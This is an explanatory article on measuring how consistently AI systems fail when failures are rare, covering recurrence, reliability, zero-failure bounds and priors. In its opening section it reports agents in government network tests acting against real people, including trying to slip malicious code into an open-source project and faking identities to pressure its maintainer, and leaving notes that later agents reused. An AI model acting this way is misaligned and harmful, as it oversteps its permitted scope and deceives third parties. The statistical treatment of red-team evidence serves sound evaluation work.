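# Measuring the consistency of AI failures when most trials show no failure

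## What does it mean for an AI system to fail consistently?

A large language model produces text by drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution, so it may handle a task safely in one run and mishandle the identical task in the next. Testers therefore record how often it fails over many runs, and then have to ask whether the underlying failure rate would be the same on another day, with other wording, or in the next version of the model. This is hard to find out for serious failures because they tend to be rare. If a system deletes a user's files once in a thousand runs, nearly every record shows no failure, and the usual statistics of consistency, which psychologists developed for exam marks and questionnaires, break down on such data.

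The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a sparse result like this in August 2026. It had asked AI agents (models that work over many steps with software tools) to break into simulated computer networks. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it.

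The agents failed in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Dividing the 19 failed actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6 per hundred runs, but this is an average count, not a probability, because one run can contribute several actions. A failure rate per action would need to divide by everything the agents did, including harmless steps. If each run had 200 steps, the same 19 failures would be spread over 24,400 steps, a rate of 0.08%, or about a hundredth of the rate per run. The count of 19 also depends on a rule for where one action ends and the next begins. In OpenAI's account of the two actions by its model GPT-5.6 Sol, a single counted action includes several separate steps.

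A *trial* is one run of a system on one prompt or task, which a scorer marks as failure or no failure. A *failure* is whatever the scoring rule counts as one, which in AISI's runs means at least one unsanctioned action. A *unit* is the prompt, system or model version whose record the tester compares with others. The *failure propensity* is the probability that a given system fails on a given kind of trial. Testers estimate it from counts because they can't observe it directly. The *base rate* is the average propensity over all the prompts or systems under study.

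With the run as the trial and the model as the unit, AISI's 8.2% describes none of the models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 runs and took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs and took two actions, both in one run. That leaves nine failing runs for Mythos 5 (21% of its runs), one for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none in the 44 runs of the other five models. The difference between models looks large and may be real, but the nine runs probably provide less evidence than nine independent failures would. AISI describes the actions as clustered, mostly in one sustained line of activity, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI also says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

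### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls Mythos 5's failures "consistent" on this evidence could mean any of three things:

- **Steady rate:** the base rate stays the same from one round of testing to the next.
- **Lasting differences:** the same units stay worse than the others.
- **Recurrence:** a prompt that failed once fails again. The *recurrence rate* is the probability that a unit which failed on one trial fails again on a fresh one.

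These can easily differ. Suppose we test one system on the same hundred prompts in March and again in June, and we know the propensities exactly, so luck plays no part.

| Case | March | June | Base rate | Worst prompt | Recurrence rate within the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving fault | Prompt 1 fails at 50%, the rest never | Prompt 2 fails at 50%, the rest never | 0.5% both times | Changes | 50% both times |
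| Fading fault | Prompt 1 fails at 50%, the rest never | Prompt 1 fails at 5%, the rest never | 0.5%, then 0.05% | Same | 50%, then 5% |
| Scattered faults | Prompt 1 fails at 5%, the rest at 0.5% | As in March | 0.545% both times | Same | 0.9% both times |

With the moving fault, the overall failure rate stays constant, and anyone who re-runs the failing prompt on the same afternoon will see it fail half the time. But the failing prompt changes over time, so a list of dangerous prompts made in March is useless in June. With the fading fault, the same prompt remains the worst while the overall failure rate drops tenfold.

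The scattered case is the least intuitive because a failure rarely recurs, even though prompt 1 is ten times as likely to fail as any other prompt in both months. Failures rarely recur because most of them come from the other 99 prompts combined. The chance that prompt 1 produced a given failure is 0.05 out of 0.545, or about 9%. If it did, the next trial of the same prompt has a 5% chance of failing. If another prompt produced the failure, that chance is 0.5%. The weighted average is about 0.9%.

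Which kind of consistency matters depends on how the answer will be used. An insurer covering thousands of agents can accept failures that occur in different places each time, as long as the total stays stable. An engineer who has to reproduce a failure to repair it needs the same failure to recur, and can make little progress when failures are scattered.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. The mix of predictable and random failures is easy to see when failures are common. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% on all ten. It therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others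 for roughly 42% of the tasks.

### What a repetition changes

Every repetition holds some things fixed and lets others vary, and a claim of consistency applies only to the things that varied. The narrowest repetition changes only the random draw and keeps the same prompt, settings and *snapshot* (a fixed, dated version of a model, as opposed to a service name whose underlying model may change). A tester can also change the wording, the date or the version. In the table above, the recurrence rate of the moving fault is 50% within March and zero from March to June, so the rate means little unless the kind of repetition is reported with it.

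Consistency over time is the sense most likely to mislead, because the idea comes from testing people. A person who answers a questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, may be tired the second time, in a worse mood, or able to remember the earlier answers. A model snapshot with fixed weights has no moods and carries no memory between fresh sessions. Fifty trials run in one minute therefore sample the same propensity to fail as fifty trials spread over a year, provided that everything around the model stays the same.

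In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) attributes variation between runs of a model to random sampling, small numerical differences in how the hardware does arithmetic, and silent updates by the provider. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable fragment each time, addresses only the sampling. Lin recommends running independent sessions through the programming interface and naming the exact model version, because chat websites may add stored memories or custom instructions. If the testing software caches replies and reuses them for identical prompts, the results will look perfectly consistent even though no second trial took place.

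The AISI runs had a version of the memory problem that no model setting would have fixed, because agents in separate sessions still shared the internet. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A fresh trial of an agent with tools therefore requires a clean environment as well as a clean session.

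### Variance, correlation and reliability

*Variance* is the mean squared distance of a set of numbers from their average, so it measures how widely they spread. If a failure is scored as 1 and no failure as 0, the variance of single trials is p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. Part of this total is variance between units, which arises because some prompts have higher propensities to fail than others. The rest is variance within units, since the same prompt can produce a failure in one trial and not in another.

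*Correlation* measures how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the correlation between two trials of the same unit, and it equals the share of the total variance that lies between units:

ρ = (variance between units) / (variance between units + variance within units)

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to AI agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They compare two evaluations that both have 73% accuracy. When ρ = 0.66, most of the variation comes from some tasks being harder than others, while at ρ = 0.30 most of it comes from the same task turning out differently on different runs. They also ran 64 trials per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use. On its hardest level, GPT-4o with web search had 6.6% accuracy and ρ = 0.304, so about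 70% of the variance was between runs of the same question.

A low ρ need not mean that the agent is erratic, though. Mustahsan and colleagues note that it can also arise when the tasks differ too little in difficulty. The scattered faults in the table are an example of this at a low base rate. Their ρ is about 0.004, compared with 0.50 for the moving fault in March, although the base rates are nearly equal and the system does not change between trials.

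*Measurement reliability* is the share of the variance in observed failure rates that reflects real differences between units. With one trial per unit, it equals ρ. More trials per unit raise it because chance variation averages out. If ρ is 0.30, within-unit variance makes up the other 0.70. Averaging over ten trials per unit reduces that 0.70 to 0.07, so reliability rises to 0.30/0.37, or 0.81. Reliability in this sense describes the measurement rather than the system, so a tester can measure with excellent reliability which prompts make a terrible system fail.

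### Same wording and new wording

Psychologists distinguish *test-retest reliability*, whether the same test gives the same result on a second occasion, from *parallel-forms reliability*, whether two differently worded versions of a test give matching results. Running one prompt repeatedly tests the first kind of reliability in a language model, and rewording the prompt tests the second.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a November 2026 study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured both on attitudes to risk. The model chose between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and a sure payment, which took eleven values from 5 to 15 tokens. It faced each choice 50 times, giving 550 answers for one version of the prompt. The researchers used these answers to estimate the sure payment that the model treats as equal to the gamble.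 They then changed the order of the options, how the options were presented and the answer format. They also tried 37 rewordings with the same content (such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%") and 31 versions with an added sentence that should not matter, such as one saying that a financial adviser will review the answer.

They measure stability across repeated runs by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the estimated amount, in tokens, so a larger number means a less stable model.

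| Model | Spread over repeated runs | Largest gap between rewordings | Largest gap between ways of presenting the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 1.459 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models on every one of these measures. The study's commentary on the table describes it as the most stable. This must be a mistake, because the study defines the figures as spreads, so larger figures mean less stability, and a later passage describes the other three models as near-perfectly stable.

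Two features of the design would not carry over to rare failures. First, the measured gap between rewordings excludes the most divergent fifth of the estimates. That is reasonable for a preference, where one odd wording may be a nuisance, but the odd wording may be the only one that triggers a rare failure. Second, each of the 550 answers helps locate the point where the model switches from the gamble to the sure payment, whereas 550 trials of a one-in-a-thousand failure would produce, on average, about half a failure.

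A model that answers consistently across repeated runs may not do so when the questions are reworded. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests of language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that answers to multiple-choice personality questionnaires are often internally consistent, while parallel-forms reliability is low. They also note that the unit of measurement is ambiguous, since some researchers treat a model as one individual and others treat it as a population of responses that different prompts elicit. A correlation across units requires several units that differ, so a tester with a single model has to compare prompts, or else report a spread, as Mikaelson and colleagues do.

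Measures that work well for common behaviour become much less useful when failures are rare. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency over repeated runs by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of successes on a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that fails half the time scores 0. With enough runs, the moving fault, which is a single reproducible defect, scores 0.99, and the scattered faults, which are close to random noise, score 0.98. Their score for rewording is accuracy on the reworded prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If rewording raises the failure rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, that score is still 0.99.

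Plain agreement between two rounds has the same weakness. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts twice, and five fail in each round. Agreement is 100% if the same five fail both times, but it is still 99% if five entirely different prompts fail in the second round, because the other 990 pass both times.

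## What can be concluded when no failure has been seen?

Suppose a tester runs 300 trials and none of them fails. The usual margin of error is about twice the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. Here p is zero, so the margin is also zero, which wrongly implies that the trials, however few there were, proved the system never fails. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article for emergency physicians, warns that the common approximate methods do not apply in this case.

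A limit that does work comes from asking how high the failure propensity could be before a clean record became surprising. Assume that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not alter the chance of failure on another. A system with failure propensity p then passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

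(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean trials the bound is 0.994%, and for 3,000 it is 0.0998%. Both are close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials, which gives 1% and 0.1%. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples of more than 30 patients. The rule is less accurate with few trials. With ten, it gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

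If the true failure rate were above the 95% upper bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than one in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

A run of 1,000 clean trials is weak evidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials, because a system that fails exactly that often would pass all of them 37% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate drops below one in a thousand only at 2,995 clean trials. The bound is much higher for small samples. In the AISI network tests, five of the seven models had no failing runs, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. The upper bound for nine clean runs is 28%. Mythos 5 had the highest failure rate in the tests, at 21%, so nine clean runs do not show that a model is any better than Mythos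 5.

### Two clean rounds do not show a steady rate

Suppose a tester runs 300 trials in January and 300 in June, and every one passes. These results don't show that the system has been stable, because the failure rate could have been anything up to about 1% on each date, and the two rates could be very different. If the rate fell from 0.5% to 0.005%, a hundredfold change, there would still be about a 22% chance of seeing no failures in either round. If it stayed at 0.1%, the chance would be 55%. The results put no upper limit on the ratio of the two rates, because either rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

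Comparing the January and June bounds doesn't show whether the failure rate changed, because with no failures each bound depends only on the number of trials. If the tester had run 3,000 clean trials in June instead of 300, the June bound would be a tenth of the January one even if the system hadn't changed. Pooling the rounds into 600 clean trials gives a bound of 0.5%, but this assumes that the rate stayed the same, which is what the tester wanted to find out.

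*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose a task has two steps, each with no failures in its own 300 trials, and adding their bounds gives a total risk of 2%. If the total were really 2%, split evenly between the steps, the chance of seeing no failures in either set of trials would be only about 0.2%. That chance reaches 5% when the total is about 1%, which is the same as the bound for one step alone.

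We also can't measure lasting differences between prompts from a clean record. When every score is zero, the intraclass correlation ρ becomes zero divided by zero, and the recurrence rate is undefined because there is no first failure to follow up. Two very different systems could produce the same record. One might fail 0.1% of the time on every prompt, giving ρ = 0. Another might always fail on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest, giving ρ = 1. Both have a base rate of 0.1%. If the tester ran the same 100 prompts three times each in both months, the first system would pass all 600 trials 55% of the time. The second would do so 90% of the time, because the 100 prompts usually wouldn't include one that it fails.

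### Repeated prompts count for less

The second system also shows why the independence assumption matters. With 100 prompts, drawn from a large population of similar ones, and 30 trials of each, there are 3,000 trials. If none fail and all are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, 29 of its 30 trials add no information, so the record is equivalent to 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%.

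Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per prompt and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same prompt. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so 3,000 trials have an effective sample size of about 194. If none of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/194, or 1.5%.

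Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only a rule of thumb, because the design effect corrects a variance. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each prompt has its own probability of failing and those probabilities follow a smooth curve called a beta distribution. For this example, the beta-binomial bound is about 0.75%, half the figure from the design effect. But the bound is about 1.5% for another population with ρ = 0.5, in which a few prompts fail half the time and many never fail.

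| How the prompts differ | ρ | Upper bound on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All have the same propensity | 0 | 0.1% |
| Propensities follow a beta distribution | 0.5 | 0.75% |
| A few fail half the time, the rest never | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| A few always fail, the rest never | 1 | 3% |

The tester cannot determine from a record without failures which row applies. They have to take ρ from an earlier record that contains failures, or guess it cautiously, and even then the conclusion depends on the shape of the differences.

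The penalty applies to claims about new prompts. If the repeats are independent, 0.1% is still a valid upper bound on the average failure rate over these same 100 prompts, however much the prompts differ. This is because, for a given average propensity, a record with no failures is most likely when all the prompts have the same propensity, which is what the rule of three assumes. Each prompt has only 30 trials, so its own failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

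Published results sometimes leave out what a reader would need to make these corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2. For four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal (1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, since they receive individual responses. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, that rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

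Rewording a prompt creates the same problem as repeating it. Test authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that with groups of 25 prompts and a correlation of just 0.1 between results in the same group, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. When a human expert sends a model a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial.

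Independence between trials is easier to defend for single questions than for agents. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) accept it when each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of the others. They exclude agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. The AISI runs had this kind of dependence, because later agents reused an earlier agent's files.

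Testers who watch for many kinds of failure at once, such as deleted files, leaked passwords and forged records, need a separate correction. Each kind that never appears has a bound of 3/n, but the chance that at least one of these bounds is wrong grows with their number. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a corrected rule, log(M/0.05)/n for M kinds of failure, and derives tighter versions. With 3,000 independent trials and 20 kinds of failure, the corrected rule raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%. With 1,000 kinds the bound is still only 0.33%, so this problem is much milder than clustering.

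### How far a clean record should move belief

Failure rates above an upper bound are hard to reconcile with the record. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the record favours one rate over another. It is the probability of the record under the first rate divided by its probability under the second.

Kaur compares a failure rate with one half as large, because safety reports often claim reductions of about that size. The example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If none of them produces a failure, the likelihood ratio of a 0.1% rate to a 0.05% rate is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. A reader who gave each rate a 50% probability beforehand should now give the higher one 44%. Repeating the calculation at other rates gives the following ratios, where 1 favours neither rate and a lower number favours the lower rate.

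| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When the higher rate is 1%, seeing no failures is strong evidence for the lower rate. It reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%, because a system that fails 1% of the time should have produced about five failures. Even a single failure favours the lower rate, since one is still well below five. When failures are rarer, seeing none is likely under both hypotheses, so it barely helps to distinguish them. A single failure is stronger evidence than no failures once the higher rate is below about 0.13%.

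The *evidential ceiling* is Kaur's term for the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. Shifting the odds tenfold between a failure rate of 1% and half that rate takes 458 prompts without a failure. For a rate of 0.1% and half that rate, it takes 4,602. With a limit of 100,000 independent trials, a result with no failures can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur calculated these figures from the number of prompts and assumed failure rates, not from measurements of any model.

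Clean results look rather weak when a rate is compared with its half. After 3,000 clean trials, the likelihood ratio between 0.1% and 0.05% is 0.22. The ratio between 0.1% and a system that never fails is 0.05, which matches the rule of three. The same trials can therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 0.1% but poor evidence that a developer has halved it. The halving comparison is the relevant one for anyone asking whether a failure rate has changed.

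Besides running more trials, developers can get stronger evidence of safety by using an attack that succeeds much more often against unsafe models than safe ones. Kaur gives the hypothetical case of an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. Getting the same increase from an ordinary list would take about 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% rate. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Few developers report either success rate, so readers usually can't tell how strong the evidence from a failed attack is.

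These conclusions apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Deployed models also receive deliberate attacks, which may look more like the test prompts. But if a failure occurs mainly on prompts that the test leaves out, finding no failures in the test puts no upper bound on how often users will see it.

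### What the prior decides

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that the failure rate is below a given value, which the upper bound cannot. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. For pass-or-fail data, the prior is usually a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which act roughly like a past record of a failures and b passes. After n trials with no failures, the parameters become a and b + n.

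A uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another standard way to represent ignorance, puts more weight close to 0% and 100%. A sceptic who has watched similar systems fail about 1% of the time might choose a = 5 and b = 495, as if they had already seen five failures in 500 trials. After 300 trials without a failure, the three priors lead to the following conclusions.

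| Prior | Average estimate of the rate | 95% sure that the rate is below | Chance that the next 300 trials are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33% | 0.99% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.17% | 0.64% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 0.63% | 1.14% | 20% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to add no information, but another 300 clean trials are about as likely as not under the uniform prior and fairly likely under the Jeffreys prior. More clean data does not resolve the differences between priors. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit is 0.10% under the uniform prior, 0.064% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.26% under the sceptic's prior. The sceptic's limit has gone from about twice the Jeffreys limit to about four times, because the sceptic's prior includes five imagined failures that clean trials dilute but never remove.

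Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no prior is neutral when the count is zero. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which none of 167 patients has a serious reaction to a new dye for X-ray images, while the old dye caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's reaction rate at 1.8%. With a prior centred on the old dye's record, the limit is 0.11%. That prior is reasonable if the new dye resembles the old one. An AI developer who takes a prior from the previous model version similarly assumes that the new version resembles it, which the test was supposed to check.

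Winkler and colleagues also object to quoting the upper bound as the cautious choice. In their example, a newborn girl is the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the rule-of-three bound is used as the false-alarm rate, she has about a 2% chance of having the disorder. With the average estimate from their prior, the chance is about 5%. The bound understates the risk to the child because it overstates the rate of false alarms. Similarly, if an automated monitor that has never raised a false alarm flags a dangerous action, a deliberately high estimate of its false-alarm rate could make the warning easier to dismiss.

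Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate results for a set of plausible priors and report the range, rather than defending one prior. In the table above, that would mean a chance of between 20% and 71% that the next 300 trials are clean. The range is wide, but it accurately reflects what 300 clean trials can support.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced the same problem at much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would fail about once every ten billion hours, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see the first failure.

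A popular way around this was to have three teams write separate versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can check the independence assumption at these rates. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a risk more than 300 times too low. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found far more joint failures than independence predicts. A developer who multiplies an AI agent's failure rate by the rate at which a monitor misses failures also assumes independence.

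The obstacle is more severe for some systems than for others. Butler and Finelli concede that testers can check a system that rarely receives inputs in operation but takes little time to test. A model that answers single questions can complete thousands of trials in a day, while an agent whose task takes hours is closer to the flight software.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. Under their version of prior ignorance, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. Its chance of surviving another t₀ is therefore 50%, which matches the result for the uniform prior above. A billion hours without failure are needed to give an even chance of a billion more. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours can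 claim a median time to failure of a million hours only by believing roughly that before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at whether a developer's track record could supply that belief. Suppose n earlier products all met the standard, and each had the same independent chance of doing so. If nothing was known about that chance beforehand, the probability that the next product will meet the standard is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After six good model versions in a row, the probability for the seventh would be 7/8. They think even this is probably optimistic, since a new product may differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. One solution they suggest is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on such low failure rates. They cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

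Later work on software reliability developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which doesn't require the assessor to specify a full prior. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%", and the method uses the prior that fits this belief and is least favourable to the claim being tested. Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most 0.1%. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.01% and the remaining 10% just above 0.1%, where the system violates the claim but is most likely to show no failures in testing. After 300 clean trials, confidence in the claim is at least 92%, and after 3,000 it is at least 99%. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01%, 3,000 clean trials support 94% confidence in the claim.

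This removes the arbitrary choice between uniform and Jeffreys priors, but the starting confidence still needs its own evidence. For conventional software, an assessor can sometimes argue that the program may contain no faults. Any probability that this is true is valuable, because the chance of failure-free operation can't fall below it, however long the program runs. That argument is harder to make for a language model, which assigns some probability to almost any text. Researchers have also extended the method to assessors who doubt that the trials are independent. In the worst cases, even a slight correlation between failures can leave an assessor seriously overconfident.

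## Why do correlations shrink when most systems almost never fail?

Once some failures appear in a record, a tester can rerun the same prompts and correlate the failure rates from the two rounds. When failures are rare, this correlation is usually low even if the system has not changed. Suppose 100 of 300 prompts fail 0.3% of the time and the other 200 never fail, so the base rate is 0.1%. With 100 trials per prompt in each round, the expected correlation between the rounds is about 0.17. Someone who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the failures were random, although the same 100 prompts produce all of them.

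Psychologists have known for over a century why correlations shrink like this, and they have formulas to correct for the shrinkage. But the standard formulas assume that measurement error is constant, which is false for counts of rare failures.

### Luck in both lists

An observed failure rate is the prompt's propensity plus an error that comes from luck. The British psychologist Charles Spearman worked out what such errors do to correlations in 1904. If the luck in one list is independent of the luck in the other, it doesn't make the lists rise and fall together, but it does spread each list out. A correlation compares the shared movement with the total spread, so it falls:

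observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of list 1 × reliability of list 2)

Psychologists call this shrinkage *attenuation*. For example, if the propensities for two kinds of failure correlate at 0.8 across prompts, and a tester measures each with a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the measurements is 0.4.

When a tester repeats the same prompts on an unchanged system, the true correlation is 1 and both lists have the same reliability. The expected correlation then equals the reliability, so with a reliability of 0.17, even perfectly stable propensities would give an expected correlation of 0.17. Precise measurements of propensities that mostly reshuffled between rounds could also give 0.17. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the tester needs to find the reliability another way.

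### Units that barely differ

Reliability depends on which units are compared as well as on the amount of error. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the example of university students, who are more alike than other people their age. The same test can therefore be less reliable among students, even if it measures each person just as precisely.

Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.90 in a broad group. If the total variance of the scores is 1, real differences account for 0.90 of it and error for 0.10. Now suppose the standard deviation in a narrower group is only 0.4 times as large, so the total variance is 0.16. If the error variance is still 0.10, real differences account for only 0.06, and the reliability is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375. This is called *restriction of range*. Safety training restricts the range of failure rates by pushing them all towards zero.

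Selection does it too. An employer who tests every applicant but hires only the high scorers can compare test scores with job performance only among the people hired. The American psychologist Robert Thorndike set out formulas for several situations of this kind, and the employer's is his "Case 2":

restricted correlation = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If r is 0.5 and u is 0.4, the correlation among those hired is 0.225. A developer has the same problem as the employer if it releases only the model versions with the lowest failure rates in testing and then checks whether those rates predicted failures in use.

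We can also invert Thorndike's formula to estimate r from the restricted correlation. This works if the relationship is a straight line and the outcomes are equally spread around the line at every score. We made a similar assumption in the reliability example when we held the error at 0.10.

### Error that shrinks with the base rate

If a prompt has failure propensity p, the failure rate observed over n trials has error variance p(1 − p)/n, so the error is smaller when failures are rarer. With 100 trials, the standard error is 3 percentage points for a prompt that fails 10% of the time, but only 0.3 points for one that fails 0.1% of the time.

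To find the reliability of a set of failure rates, we put this error into the definition of reliability as the real share of the variance:

reliability = Var(p) / (Var(p) + [average of p(1 − p)]/n)

Var(p) is the variance of the true propensities between units. If every propensity is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the average of p(1 − p) is close to the base rate, which we can write as μ. It also helps to measure the spread of the propensities relative to the base rate. The *coefficient of variation*, or CV, is their standard deviation divided by μ, so Var(p) = CV²μ². Substituting and simplifying gives

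reliability = E / (E + 1/CV²)

where E = nμ is the expected number of failures per unit.

In the opening example, the propensities have a mean of 0.1% and a CV of √2, so 1/CV² is 0.5. With 100 trials per prompt, E is 0.1, so the reliability is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. More trials raise the reliability as follows.

| Trials per prompt | Expected failures per prompt | Reliability, and expected retest correlation |
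|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1,170 | 1.17 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 4,500 | 4.5 | 0.90 |

*Psychometric Tests* (2026), which calculates the losses from decisions based on unreliable scores, concludes that sorting people into classes often requires a reliability above 0.7. If the same standard applies to sorting prompts into dangerous and safe ones, the tester in this example needs about 1,170 trials of each prompt, or 350,000 in all. A tenth as many would be enough if the base rate were 1% and the CV were the same, because reliability then depends on the number of failures.

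The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so testing 3,000 prompts instead of 300 would estimate the correlation of 0.17 more precisely but would not raise it. The relative spread has a large effect. If half the prompts failed 0.05% of the time and half 0.15%, the base rate would still be 0.1%, but the CV would be 0.5. Reliability with 2,000 trials per prompt would then be 0.33 instead of 0.80, and reaching 0.90 would take 36,000 trials per prompt.

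The short formula is inaccurate if even one prompt fails often. In the "moving fault" from the first section, the single faulty prompt fails half the time, so its p(1 − p) is half of p. The short formula therefore overstates the error and gives a reliability of 0.33 for single trials, compared with 0.50 from the full formula.

### What the textbook correction gets wrong

Suppose a developer cuts a model's propensity to fail tenfold on every prompt. The old version had a base rate of 1% and a CV of √2, and 450 trials per prompt measured its failure rates with a reliability of 0.90. In the new version, the variance of the propensities is a hundredth as large, but the error variance falls only tenfold, so the reliability drops to 0.47. If the error variance had stayed constant, the reliability would have dropped to 0.009/0.109, or 0.08.

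Starting from the observed spread, as the textbook correction does, gives an even worse result. The observed variance has fallen from 1 to 0.019, of which 0.009 is real and 0.010 is error. The tester doesn't know that split, assumes the error is still 0.10, and calculates a reliability of 1 − 0.10/0.019, or about −4, even though reliability can't be negative.

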